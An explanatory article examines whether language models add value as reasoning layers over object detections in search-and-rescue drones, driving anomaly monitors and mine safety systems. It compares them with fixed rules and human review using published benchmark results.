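# Language models as reasoning layers over computer-vision detections in safety-critical robots

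## From a detected object to a recommended action

A robot with a camera usually has a vision system, software that finds objects in the camera's images. In some recent designs, a language model then interprets the detected objects and recommends an action. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in answer to a prompt. Here the prompt contains the detected objects and a description of the robot's task. The model serves as a reasoning layer between perception and control.

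A search-and-rescue drone looking for a missing person may detect a backpack at a trailhead. The backpack could be the best lead of the day if the missing person is an adult hiker, but it probably belongs to someone else if the missing person is a small child. The image and the vision system's output are the same in both cases, so the reasoning layer has to use information from outside the image to distinguish them.

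### What a detector supplies

An object detector takes an image and returns a set of detections. Each detection is a box drawn around one object, with a class label and a confidence score. A detection of a backpack might read "backpack, 0.83", plus four numbers that fix the box's position. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), developers usually choose the categories in advance, train the detector to locate objects in those categories and treat everything else as background, and then pick the confidence threshold that works best on familiar test images. The detector drops every box that scores below the threshold.

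A closed-set detector is a vision model that can name only the object classes in its training data. When it meets an object outside those classes, it may give the object a familiar label or return nothing at all. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) gives the example of a zebra labeled as a horse because the training data included horses but no zebras. Montoya and colleagues measured how often Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, returned nothing on images chosen for their unfamiliar content. A version trained on driving scenes returned no boxes above the confidence threshold for 59% of the images in one test set. A version with 20 everyday categories did better but still returned none for 27% and 36% of the images in two such sets.

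The type of error depends partly on how closely the object resembles the known classes. Montoya and colleagues found that detectors locate similar objects more easily but also mistake them for those classes more often, while they tend to miss very different objects altogether. Missing an object is arguably worse for a search team, since a wrong label at least marks a spot where somebody can look again. These tests also used ordinary photographs, and drone images are harder. In *Drone-PUR*, a collection of test questions about drone images, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report that over 90% of the regions relevant to a question fill less than 1% of the image.

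An open-vocabulary detector removes part of the problem. It looks for whatever objects a user names in text, including classes that nobody trained it to label. *DroneGround* (2026) describes such models as interpreting visual concepts through language instead of fixed class labels. A search team can ask for "red mitten" or "broken glasses" on the morning of the search. However, somebody still has to think of the mitten, and the detector still returns only a box, a label and a score, with no indication of whether the object is relevant to the search.

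A search on Monviso, a 3,841-metre peak in the Italian Alps, shows how much work remains after software flags something. Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old climber, disappeared there in September 2024, and OECD's *AI-Assisted Drone Search Locates Missing Mountaineer in Italian Alps* (2026) records months of failed searches by people. In July 2025, according to Explorersweb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*, drones took 2,600 images of the north face in five hours. Software processed them in an afternoon and flagged a cluster of red pixels, which turned out to be the dead man's helmet. The software was looking for unusual colours and shapes, so people had to recognise that a red dot in a gully could be a climber. Digital Watch's *AI helps solve alpine rescue mystery* notes that people still had to check the findings by hand.

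### What a language model adds, and where it sits

Robots could move about competently long before language models arrived. Biggie (2024), in *Natural Language-Driven Situational Awareness for Autonomous Robots*, lists the conventional parts: a planner that works with distances, software that builds a map and tracks the robot's position in it, and a fixed scheme for switching between behaviours. These parts are poorly suited to the high-level decisions a person would make, because none of them represents what objects mean. A language model has learned a great deal about what objects mean from text, and can connect a backpack with hiking, and hiking with trails. Its weakness, in Biggie's account, is that it works on words while the robot has sensor readings, so engineers have to tie the words to physical things, which roboticists call grounding.

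A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can compare the colour of the pack in the picture with the hiker's description. But its reasoning depends on how well it perceives the image. Wu and colleagues separate three abilities. In one of their scenes, a model must first find the ducks and the fences (perception), then see that the fences form an enclosure (understanding), and then explain why all the ducks are in the pond (reasoning). Across the 22 models they tested, perception and reasoning scores had a correlation of 0.95. That alone does not prove that better perception causes better reasoning, since larger models tend to do better at both. However, tests in which Wu and colleagues hid individual clues in the images also suggest that reasoning depends on perception.

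Information usually passes from perception to the reasoning layer, then to mission planning, and finally to flight control. Mission planning determines which area to search next and which drone to send, while flight control keeps the aircraft stable and on course. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch*, a survey by Han, Quan and colleagues (2026), places the language model between human instructions and the planning software. They insist that the model does not replace that software, because specialised modules still have to guarantee that a plan is physically possible. Speed is another reason to keep the model away from the controls. The Clue Analysis Pipeline, a drone search system that Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) present in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, took 12 seconds on average to process one clue, which is fast enough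 to redirect a search but far too slow to avoid obstacles such as trees.

*SkySearcher* (2026) describes a drone with this division of labour. Before take-off, a large language model on a remote server turns the operator's request into a list containing the target object, related cues, and the spatial relationships between them. In flight, a small vision-language model on board processes each image, and its predictions update a map of where the target probably is. A separate planner, rather than the vision-language model, uses the map to choose the viewpoint expected to provide the most information. Because objects are easy to misidentify from high altitude, another module makes a final check once the drone detects the target with enough confidence.

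### How searchers reason about a missing person

Search teams had methods for weighing evidence long before drones, and newer systems borrow them. Teams organise a search around the last known point, the place where the missing person was last reliably known to be. NSARC's *Land Search and Rescue Addendum* (2011), official guidance from a committee of US federal agencies, calls this the last known position and allows either clues or witnesses to establish it. A backpack found at the trailhead can therefore move the last known point there if someone confirms it is the hiker's.

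From that point, searchers estimate where the person could have gone, which depends on who the person is. The lost-person profile records age, condition, clothing and activity. Robert Koester's handbook *Lost Person Behavior* (dbS Productions) sorts people first by mental status, then by age if they are 15 or under, and then by what they were doing. Koester calculated how far people in each category typically travel. For example, searchers usually find school-age children within a mile of the last known position, more than half of them in buildings, yards or vehicles, according to Social Science Space. A healthy adult is more likely to go farther and to follow trails.

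In the narrow sense that matters for drones, a clue is a detected object that may indicate where a missing person is or has been. Search managers use the word more broadly. JIBC's *Search and Rescue Glossary* (2018), which records usage in British Columbia, applies it to any evidence, sign or information that reduces uncertainty about what the person did or intended. In both senses a clue must reduce uncertainty, so an object that leaves the searchers' estimates unchanged does not count as a clue.

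Those estimates take the form of a probability of area, the estimated chance that the missing person is in a given part of the search region. NSARC multiplies it by the probability of detection, the chance that searchers would find the person if the person were there:

probability of success = probability of area × probability of detection

Detection depends on how thoroughly the team covers the ground. Coverage, C, is the area effectively swept divided by the area's actual size, and the guidance puts the probability of detection at 1 − e^(−C). A coverage of 1 gives about 63%. If the area has a 50% chance of containing the person, the search has about a 32% chance of success (0.5 × 0.63). Searching the same ground again raises that chance by less each time and can never bring it above 50%, but a good clue can, because it changes the probability that the person is in the area.

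Teams need that help because they are short of time. In *Search Is a Time-Critical Event* (2007), Adams, Schmidt and colleagues, emergency medicine researchers at Oregon Health & Science University, analyzed seven years of Oregon missions. They found that time was the most important variable in whether a missing person is found alive, and that finding survivors becomes unlikely after 51 hours of searching.

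A drone has much less time. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) reports flight times of 60 and 40 minutes for its two drone models. NSARC's planning rule sets aside 15% of the time on scene for investigating sightings and making turns. On a 40-minute flight, that is at most six minutes, because travel to the area reduces the time on scene. A two-minute detour to look at something red in a tree would use at least a third of that allowance.

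### The backpack at the trailhead

Cleland-Huang and colleagues use the backpack to explain CAIRN, their system for letting drones act on clues. In their scenario, a drone searching for an adult hiker detects the pack, moves closer, and confirms that it matches the description of the hiker's, so a search along the trail now looks promising. In a search for a missing child, the same pack would matter much less because it does not match the child's, although it could raise questions about the presence of an unrelated adult.

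Suppose, using invented numbers, that planners give the trail a 30% chance of containing the hiker, and that a matching pack is four times as likely to be at the trailhead if the hiker took the trail as if the hiker went elsewhere. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, finding the pack multiplies the odds of 30 to 70 by four, giving 120 to 70, or about 63%. In the child's case, an adult stranger's pack is about equally likely to be there whichever way the child went, so the multiplier is close to one and a 30% chance stays at about 30%.

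Relevance therefore depends on the object, the person and the place together, which makes it impractical to write fixed rules. A programmer could write "if backpack, search the trail", then add an exception for children and another for a child whose parent was carrying the pack, but would have to start again for spectacles, smoke or a hat floating in a lake. Cleland-Huang and colleagues judge it infeasible to define in advance what every possible clue-like object means and how to respond to it. A language model can estimate both for combinations that nobody foresaw.

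The estimate can be wrong, and some errors are hard to notice. A language model can hallucinate, stating something its input does not support, or give a clue too much weight. Search managers already know that people make the second mistake. JIBC lists "scenario lock", in which people believe so completely in one scenario that they commit every resource to it and consider no alternatives.

### Describing, advising, deciding

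The damage from a wrong estimate depends on what the designers let the model do with it. Han and colleagues list many jobs for language models in drone systems, including parsing instructions, coordinating aircraft and criticising plans. For safety, the main consideration is how directly the model's output affects the aircraft's movement, and three roles cover the range.

| Role | The model's output for the backpack | What follows | Safeguards |
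|---|---|---|---|
| Describe | A large black backpack, upright, beside the trail sign | A person judges whether it matters | The person sees the image next to the words |
| Advise | It matches the hiker's pack; search the trail | A person or separate software accepts or refuses | As above, plus a check of the advice against other evidence |
| Decide | An order to search the trail | The drone goes | As above, plus limits on what the model may order and a supervisor who can step in |

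Some research systems already let a language model decide what the robot does. *Spatial-Semantic Reasoning using Large Language Models for Efficient UAV Search Operations* (2026) describes a drone search in which the model scores how likely the target is to be near each detected object. If the score is high enough, the drone searches around that object. At a still higher score, the model concludes that the object is the target and ends the search. A mistake at this point is more serious than a wrong description, which would only confuse an observer for a few seconds, because the drone returns home without having found the target.

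Hard limits on altitude, airspace and battery do not catch every bad plan. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues point out that a plan can be physically safe and still wrong for the mission, for instance because it contradicts the evidence or uses scarce flight time on an unlikely area. Their experiments give some support to the idea that safeguards should increase as the model takes on a larger role. In simulated searches, their Clue Analysis Pipeline, running on GPT-4o, correctly judged the relevance of 57 out of 60 clues and never marked an irrelevant object as relevant. They concluded that outside checks add little at that stage and matter most once the model proposes where to search, since it can understand a clue correctly and still propose searching an area the missing person could not have reached.

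The sample was only sixty clues, all from staged scenarios. The three errors were relevant clues that the pipeline dismissed. In one scenario, a bird had flown in front of the object, and in another, the model did not correctly interpret campfire smoke. A dismissed clue never leads to a plan, so checking the plans cannot recover it. The pipeline therefore also shows rejected clues to the operator, who can choose whether to review them.

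## Deciding whether the task needs a language model

The Clue Analysis Pipeline judged clues well in staged searches, but the job may not require a language model. A search team could send each detection straight to a person, or a programmer could write fixed rules for the most important situations. Both options are cheaper than a language model and easier to check. Researchers have compared language models with simpler methods in driving, drone search and coal mining, and the benefit varies widely.

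### Familiar objects in misleading combinations

Some of the early motivation came from Tesla cars. One car's software registered a stream of traffic lights passing through the vehicle, because a truck on the road was carrying lights that were not in use. Other Teslas braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The detector arguably made no mistake in either case, since the objects did look like traffic lights and stop signs. The car could not infer that a light on the back of a truck does not direct traffic.

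*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) defines a semantic anomaly as an unusual combination of individually familiar things, such as a traffic light on a truck, that misleads the system as a whole. Conventional monitors tend to miss these anomalies because they check one component at a time. They measure how far an image lies from the training data, or how uncertain the detector's outputs are, and a traffic light on a truck can pass both checks.

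Their own monitor ran twice a second. OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector, searched each camera image for items on a prepared list, which paired objects with settings such as "near the road" or "on the bridge". Software wrote the results into a prompt. OpenAI's language model text-davinci-003 then answered four questions about each object in turn: whether it is common on the road, whether it could influence the car, whether the car could drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The prompt included a worked example with a pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon, which a car might mistake for a green light.

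The team built 69 cases by hand in CARLA, a driving simulator. Ten had ordinary stop signs and ten had ordinary traffic lights. In 16 cases the car passed a billboard or poster showing a stop sign, and in 18 it met a truck carrying a traffic light. The last 15 put an aeroplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot or a train in the next lane. The anomalies made the simulated car stop in dangerous places, such as the middle of an intersection.

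Elhafsi and colleagues compared the language model with two conventional monitors. SCOD estimates the detector's uncertainty, while the Mahalanobis method measures how different an image looks from ordinary driving scenes.

| Monitor | Semantic anomalies caught | False alarms with no anomaly in view | Detector errors caught (separate test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, using OWL-ViT's descriptions | 92% | 22% | 9% |
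| Language model, using correct descriptions | 100% | 8% | – |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% |
| Mahalanobis | 48% | 21% | 39% |

The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single alarm at any moment while an anomaly was in view counted as catching it, whereas false alarms were counted observation by observation. If an anomaly stays in view for five seconds, the monitor gets ten chances to catch it, and random alarms on 22% of observations would succeed 92% of the time. Lenient scoring doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since the Mahalanobis method raised false alarms about as often and caught only half as many anomalies. The second row of the table is more convincing because, given correct descriptions, the language model caught every anomaly with false alarms on 8% of observations. Random alarms at that rate would catch about 57%.

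Most of the problems therefore came from the descriptions. OWL-ViT kept reporting objects "on a billboard" in scenes that had no billboard, and at ordinary traffic lights the monitor raised false alarms on 46% of observations. With correct descriptions, that rate fell to 15%. The language model also made errors of its own. It flagged a roadside building as a hazard, and it classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal, with the explanation that a car should be able to obey stop signs. Listing the same objects in a different order reversed both answers.

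At two observations a second, a 22% false-alarm rate means a false alarm every 2.3 seconds on average, and an 8% rate means one about every six seconds, so both rates are too high for the system to trigger the brakes.

The last column of the table comes from a test in which the detector itself drew a wrong box or chose a wrong label. The language model caught almost none of these errors, although it raised false alarms on 42% of the observations where the detector was right. SCOD caught most of the errors with a similar false alarm rate. The language model's misses are expected, because it received only text, and a wrong label reads just like a right one. A robot with a language model therefore still needs a separate check on its detector.

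### A robot arm that failed for other reasons

Elhafsi and colleagues also tried the idea on a simulated robot arm that had to put coloured blocks into coloured bowls. Its controller, CLIPort, is a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In some runs the team added an object that resembled a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head next to purple blocks. In others they added a harmless one, such as a honey dipper.

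The language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and only 16% of the harmless objects, while a conventional monitor flagged 51% and 24%. The arm sometimes mistook the spatula for a block, so the worry was realistic.

But the flags did not help predict whether the arm would fail. Across 250 runs with a lookalike on the table, the language model flagged 113 of the 136 runs that failed and 103 of the 114 that succeeded. Flagged runs failed 52% of the time, compared with 54% for all runs.

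CLIPort failed in about 30% of runs even with nothing extra on the table, often by reaching repeatedly for an empty spot. Those failures had no cause that anyone could describe in words. The simulated car's planner, by contrast, followed explicit rules about stop signs and lights, so a person or a language model could work out what would confuse it. A language model can help with a robot that misreads situations but has much less to offer one that fails erratically. A team can find out which kind it has by going through past failures before adding a language model.

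### Searching for victims in simulation

Text-davinci-003 is long out of date, and newer vision-language models can process the image directly, which avoids some of the information loss from describing a scene in words. In *ESARBench*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents built on one of these models, Qwen3.5-Plus, could find missing people from a simulated drone.

The benchmark has 600 tasks on four maps that reproduce terrain from the Aotai Trail, the Lop Nur desert, K2 and the Dapeng coast. The largest map covers 5 by 5 kilometres. Zhang and colleagues modelled 12 incidents on real rescues, captured each at several moments to get 60 snapshots, and then varied the weather, the time of day and the drone's starting point. They scattered 12 kinds of clue, including tents, backpacks, discarded clothing and campfires. A drone gets credit for finding a victim if it reports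 a position close enough to the true one.

The evaluation covered nine methods. Half of the clue score is for locating clues, and the other half is for both locating them and naming them correctly. All scores are percentages.

| Method | How it chooses where to fly | Victims found | Victims found, weighted by time | Clue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 2.65 | 2.47 | 1.51 |
| Direct control | The model picks each movement from the front camera view | 3.45 | 1.80 | 2.39 |
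| NavGPT | The model picks movements from written captions | 5.92 | 1.36 | 3.30 |
| UniGoal | Matches the scene to objects named in the briefing | 6.47 | 0.74 | 2.94 |
| SemExp | Explores with a map of labelled objects | 6.83 | 1.21 | 2.47 |
| Frontier exploration | Heads for the edge of the mapped area | 8.19 | 2.05 | 3.40 |
| SPF | The model points to a spot in the image and the drone flies there | 8.84 | 0.94 | 3.53 |
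| VLFM | Ranks the edges of the mapped area by how well the view matches the briefing | 9.12 | 3.17 | 2.92 |
| APEX | The model guides a 3D map of promising places, unexplored space and obstacles | 13.89 | 0.87 | 4.14 |

Frontier exploration, a 1997 method that doesn't use the meaning of objects, found more than twice as many victims as the vision-language model in direct control, which barely beat random flight. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning helps only inside a proper search structure, and their results support this conclusion.

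APEX found the most victims, 13.9% against 8.2% for frontier exploration. Some of that lead may come from its 3D map and its memory of where it has been, since the experiment did not separate their effects from the language model's. The lead also varied with difficulty. APEX found about twice as many victims on the simple tasks (27.8% against 13.3%), fewer on the hard ones (6.2% against 10.5%), and more again on the extreme ones.

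APEX falls below frontier exploration, and even below random flight, when the score accounts for time. The time-weighted score multiplies the share of victims found by the share of the allowed time left at the end. The drop is partly an artefact, because APEX cannot recognise that a mission is complete and may keep flying long after it has located someone, while random flights seem to score better because they end early. Still, a team with a 40-minute battery would want to know when to bring the drone home.

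### The claimed advantage in finding clues

Zhang and colleagues write that methods using a language model have a clear advantage at discovering clues. They compare four such methods, which average 3.48 on the clue score, with SemExp and VLFM, which average 2.70. The comparison leaves out frontier exploration, which scored 3.40 without a language model, and direct control, which scored 2.39 with one. Including both changes the averages to 3.26 with a language model and 2.93 without, which narrows the gap from 0.78 to 0.33 points. Two of the original four methods, NavGPT and UniGoal, scored lower than frontier exploration. The advantage is slight at best and depends on which methods are included.

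Another difficulty with reading the clue score as a measure of understanding is that all nine methods reported clues and victims through the same detector, YOLO-World. Their scores differ mainly because some drones flew to places that brought a clue into view and others didn't. An agent that understood why a tent mattered would get no credit for that unless it then flew to a better place. The shared detector also limits what a stronger model than Qwen3.5-Plus could achieve here, because YOLO-World would still have to recognise the victim once the drone arrived.

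### Looking where things are usually found

Several search methods, including *Spatial-Semantic Reasoning* and *SkySearcher*, rely on a language model's knowledge of which things tend to occur together. With this knowledge, a drone looking for a car can follow a road instead of sweeping a whole forest.

Comparing VLFM with frontier exploration gives a rough test of how much this kind of knowledge adds, because both fly to the edges of the mapped area and differ mainly in how they choose among them. Frontier exploration ignores meaning, while VLFM uses a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, which is much simpler than a model that writes out its reasoning. VLFM found 9.1% of victims and frontier exploration found 8.2%. VLFM also did better on time but had a lower clue score. The difference in victims found could easily be noise. If the 600 tasks were independent trials,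 chance alone would typically move a score near 8% by about one percentage point, and the true uncertainty is larger because all the tasks come from 12 incidents.

VLFM beat three of the four more elaborate language-model methods at finding victims. A team that wants some semantic guidance may get most of the available benefit from simple image-text matching, though one benchmark is weak evidence for this.

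Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results of NavGPT and UniGoal to their origins in ground navigation, which leaves them poorly prepared for wide outdoor views and three-dimensional movement. The knowledge itself may also be a problem, because knowing what is usually found together is probably more useful for finding things that stay put. A kettle will still be near the sink tomorrow because people keep it there, but a jacket on a hillside marks where a hiker was at one moment, and the hiker may have walked for hours since.

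### Fixed rules in a coal mine

The most direct comparison between a language model and fixed rules comes from underground mining. *From 3D Perception to Safety Reasoning* (Ranasinghe, Raval and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that combines a laser scanner and a camera to make a coloured 3D scan of a tunnel. Software labels the people, machines and structures in the scan and records their movements over the past ten seconds and the distances between them.

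Five main rules then run on every update. One raises an alert when a person comes within 1.5 metres of an active machine. Another raises an alert when a machine is moving towards someone and would be that close within three seconds. The other three cover blind spots, crowding and poor light.

The team staged 115 hazards, some in a simulator and some by inserting scans of real people and vehicles into scans of a real tunnel. Of these, 65 were of kinds that the rules covered. The rules caught all 65, raised no false alarms during normal operation, and took about a millisecond. (The published threshold for crowding requires four people within four metres of a machine, yet the crowding scenes contained two or three, so a different rule may have fired in some of them.)

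Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model running on local hardware, then received the same records as text and found 22 of another 25 hazards, raising the total from 65 to 87. In two of the three cases it missed, the next program could not read its output. The last 25 hazards depended on events further back in time. The system caught 20 of these when it also looked up records of similar past scenes and added them to the prompt, bringing the total to 107.

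These gains are real but depend heavily on the choice of hazards. Ranasinghe and colleagues wrote the rules and also picked the 50 hazards outside them. A list with more close approaches and fewer odd situations would have made the language model look less valuable. Some of the 50 also seem to fall outside the rules only because nobody had written rules for them yet. They include a worker who stays motionless for a long time, a worker who spends longer and longer in a dangerous area, and repeated near misses between the same person and machine. A programmer could cover all of these with a timer and a counter.

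Other hazards are much harder to write down in advance, and the best argument for the language model is one that nobody staged. The labelling software had no category for roof bolts, the steel rods that hold up a mine roof, so it marked them as patches of uncertainty. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct identified the patches as roof supports from the way they lined up, and pointed out a stretch of tunnel where there seemed to be too few. No rule in the system could have flagged that stretch, though only an inspection could determine whether the roof there was weak.

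Ranasinghe and colleagues report the false alarms for the rules but give no rate for the language model, which is the figure a mine operator would need most. The model makes an assessment every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 86 false warnings daily. The driving monitor's false-alarm rate was at least 8%, even with perfect descriptions. Staff who receive dozens of false warnings a day are likely to stop reading them, and would then miss the 22 extra hazards.

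The paper gives the language model an advisory role. The rules still handle immediate alerts, partly because the model needs 6.7 seconds to answer and partly because an inspector can check a rule against the mine's safety code. The paper also tests skipping the labelling step by feeding raw 3D scans to PointLLM, a language model for such data, but PointLLM described people in scenes that contained none.

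### The red helmet on Monviso

The search for Nicola Ivaldo is the strongest real-world case for leaving the language model out. Some of the reasoning took place before any drone took off. Explorersweb reports that the search focused on the north face, an area of 183 hectares, because of data from Ivaldo's phone, which had last connected to a tower near Pinerolo.

Italy's mountain rescue corps had spent about a year and a half adapting the software, which had a narrow task. According to Fox News, it highlighted objects that did not match their surroundings. Explorersweb does not mention a language model. The press accounts are brief, so the software may have used one, but nothing they describe would require it.

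A person can decide in a few seconds whether a red dot on a rock face might be a helmet. The hard part was the number of pictures. Newser's *AI Helps Rapidly Crack Yearlong Mystery in Alps* reports that people would have needed weeks or months to go through them all, while the software needed a single afternoon. A wrong flag would have taken only a moment of a rescuer's attention. The drones had finished taking pictures before the analysis began, so no aircraft was draining its battery while waiting for an answer.

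One success is not enough to show how often the method works, and the conditions in this case were favourable. The helmet was bright red, and Ivaldo had been missing for more than ten months, so a slower review would not have led to a death. The detection software might not have flagged a hiker in a grey jacket on grey rock. A language model that interprets detections would not have helped then, because there would have been no detection to interpret.

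### Choosing between a person, rules and a language model

A sensible first step is to try writing a rule that detects the dangerous condition. If an engineer can state that condition in quantities the sensors measure, such as distance, speed or duration, a rule is the better tool. It runs almost instantly, gives the same answer for the same readings and leaves a record that an inspector can follow. A rule suits both the motionless miner and a drone with a low battery.

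When nobody can write the rule, a person can often judge the picture. This works if there are few enough flags to review and the robot can wait or do something useful in the meantime. If the software flags 100 spots after a flight and a rescuer needs 30 seconds for each, the review takes 50 minutes. That is acceptable in a recovery but may be too slow when someone is injured and the temperature is falling. A person can also judge the backpack at the trailhead if a single drone is flying, the radio link works and an operator is free, because the operator has read the description of the missing hiker and can compare the pack with it immediately.

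A language model becomes worth using when that operator is unavailable, either because several drones are sending clues at once or because a ridge has blocked the link. Even then, the team should know how much harm a wrong answer could do. One pointless two-minute detour does little harm, but the search may not recover if the model mistakes an object for the missing person and sends the drone home. The team should also measure false alarms during ordinary operation, using the same detector that will fly on the drone. In the driving experiments, replacing perfect descriptions with a real detector's output raised false alarms from 8% to 22%.

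These considerations conflict in the case of the truck carrying traffic lights. Nobody had written a rule for it, and no remote operator could answer in time, so it seems to need a language model. But it would be unsafe to let a monitor stop a car on a freeway if it raises a false alarm every few seconds. At that error rate, it is safer to use the monitor to save unusual scenes for engineers to review later, when a false alarm takes only a little of their time.

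## Detecting objects and describing them to the language model

A text-only language model can reason only about what its prompt describes, so a reasoning layer built on one depends heavily on which objects the detector finds and how software describes them. This is why imperfect descriptions caused many false alarms in the driving experiments of Elhafsi and colleagues.

### How a detector matches an image to words

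OWL-ViT, the detector in those experiments, combines two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Both produce embeddings, lists of numbers in which similar meanings get similar values. Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues explain in *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* that the image network divides a picture into square patches and produces a box and an embedding for each one. The text network produces an embedding for each phrase the user supplies, such as "backpack" or "red hat". For every box and phrase, the detector compares the two embeddings to estimate the probability that the phrase describes what is in the box.

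The comparison works because the team trained both networks together on 3.6 billion images with accompanying text, which moved the embeddings of matching images and text closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart. The detector then learned to locate objects from about two million images with boxes drawn around the objects. OWL-ViT can therefore often find an object that was not boxed in its training images, provided the earlier images and text covered it.

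Cheng, Song and colleagues (2024), in *YOLO-World*, built a faster detector on the same principle. For a box with embedding e and a phrase with embedding w, the matching score is:

score = α × cos(e, w) + β

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training sets the constants α and β, which scale and shift the scores. If a box has a cosine of 0.30 with "backpack" and 0.12 with "rock" (invented figures), "backpack" is the better match. The phrases don't change between images, so software can encode them once before the flight and build the resulting embeddings into the detector. YOLO-World then processes 52 images a second on a V100 graphics card.

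Relationships between objects are harder to detect. According to *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026), YOLO-World compresses each phrase into a single embedding, so it cannot explicitly match the separate words for attributes, locations and relations. If asked for "backpack beside the trail sign", it may return any backpack, or the sign.

### Newer detectors and the view from above

Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, present a detector from Meta that outlines objects pixel by pixel. It accepts short noun phrases, example images or both. SAM 3 estimates separately whether the object is in the picture at all and which region matches it, and then multiplies the two:

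score = P(present) × P(region matches, if present)

SAM 3 scores a detection by multiplying how closely the object matches a label by the probability that the image contains any such object. A rock that is a 90% match for "backpack" therefore scores only 0.18 if the probability of a backpack being in the image is 20%. On LVIS, a test with about 1,200 object categories, SAM 3 scored 48.8 out of 100 for average precision, which reflects both missed objects and false detections, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system.

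Other recent detectors also accept more than text. *YOLOE-26* (2026) describes a fast model that can match objects against a phrase, an example picture or a built-in vocabulary. If a missing hiker owns an unusual jacket, a photograph of it from the family could help a search team look for the hiker.

These detectors do much worse on images from the air. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five of them on 3,592 drone and satellite images without extra training. OWLv2, the successor to OWL-ViT, did best, but it found only 25% of the 86,558 labelled objects and produced 2.2 false detections for every correct one. YOLO-World found 1.5%, which may help explain the low clue scores in ESARBench, where every simulated drone relied on that detector.

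The test was hard partly because some categories, such as oil tankers and liquid cargo ships, look nearly identical from above, and a box with the wrong name counts as an error. A tent should be easier to name, but SAM 3 also struggled on DIOR, a collection of overhead images with only 20 categories. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) reports a score of 11.7 there, compared with 48.8 on LVIS by a similar measure. SAM 3's lead over four other detectors with text prompts was "real but narrow". Discarding its detections of categories absent from an image raised its score modestly, and example images raised it far more.

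Small size is one reason for the difficulty. Suppose a drone's frame covers a strip of ground 80 metres wide. One version of OWL-ViT shrinks the frame to 768 pixels across, so a half-metre backpack spans about five pixels. Each of the model's 32-pixel patches covers roughly three metres of ground from side to side, so most of the patch containing the backpack shows grass and rock. Cutting the frame into tiles preserves more detail, but the detector then has to process every tile.

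### Somebody still writes the list

If a searcher lists "backpack", "tent" and "jacket", an open-vocabulary detector will miss a walking pole or report it under the wrong name.

Listing everything that might matter does not solve this, because long lists can make the detector perform worse. When Tsourveloudis gave Grounding DINO, another open-vocabulary detector, all 80 category names at once, it found 218 of the 86,558 objects. When it received only the categories present in each image, about three on average, and searched for them one at a time, it found 3,409. Tsourveloudis concludes that confusion between categories is the main bottleneck, which seems too strong because the detector still missed 96% of the objects when it had exactly the right words. A search team also would not know those words in advance. The result supports keeping lists short, but shorter lists leave out more unexpected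 objects.

A language model can write the list from the mission briefing, as in *SkySearcher*, though its list may omit the walking pole too. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes prompt-free detection, in which a language model names whatever regions the detector picks out. This removes the need for a list, but the detector still has to pick out the pole as an object.

### Twelve real driving failures

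The choice of list matters a great deal in one of the few tests on real failures. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) collected 12 scenes of the kind that had confused self-driving cars, including a truck carrying inactive traffic lights, a car with a picture of cyclists on its back, and lines of road salt that resembled lane markings. OWL-ViT searched each image for about 70 ordinary road objects and 12 unusual ones. Software turned the detections into text. From this text, four language models each classified the scene as normal or an anomaly and gave a confidence score.

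The 12 unusual phrases described the same 12 scenes. They included "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights" and "rear of a truck with printed graphics resembling stop signs". A language model that receives the stop-sign phrase does not have to work out that the signs are fake, because the person who wrote the list has already done so.

All 48 published answers are "anomaly", with confidence scores from 5% to 95%. It is unclear whether a score of 5% means a weak guess or that the model judged the scene normal. If only scores of 50% or more count, the models recognised 38 of the 48 anomalies. Llama 3.1 8B recognised 11 of its 12, Mixtral 8x7B 10, Nemotron 70B 9 and Qwen2.5 7B 8. For the truck with traffic lights, Nemotron gave a score of 18%, while the other three models gave at least 60%.

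Loukas and colleagues tested no ordinary scenes, so they could not measure a false-alarm rate. A program that printed "anomaly" every time would have produced the same 48 answers. A model can also be right for the wrong reason. In one scene, a pedestrian dummy stood behind a curtain of water, but the phrase given to the models mentioned only workers spraying water across a road. The models still flagged the scene as an anomaly, with 70% to 92% confidence.

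The results suggest that fairly small language models can often recognise a hazard when the description names it, and that different models can give very different confidence scores for the same scene. They cannot show whether the system would catch a failure beyond the twelve tested. Testing that would require writing the list before seeing the scenes, and including scenes of ordinary traffic.

### Choosing the confidence threshold

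A low confidence threshold passes on more real clues but also more noise. Loukas and colleagues used a higher threshold for ordinary objects and a lower one for the unusual phrases, reasoning that a rare anomaly may matter even when the detector's confidence is low.

Whether that makes sense depends on the costs. Let B be the benefit of passing on a real object and C the cost of passing on a false one. Passing on a detection is worthwhile if its probability of being correct is above:

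p = C / (B + C)

Suppose a false detection wastes two minutes of flight, while a real backpack saves 18 minutes of searching. The threshold for backpacks should be 2 / (18 + 2), or 10%. For an object that would save only two minutes, it should be 50%. A lower threshold for rare objects is therefore justified when finding them saves a lot of time. Rarity alone is a reason for caution, because most weak detections of a very rare object will be false.

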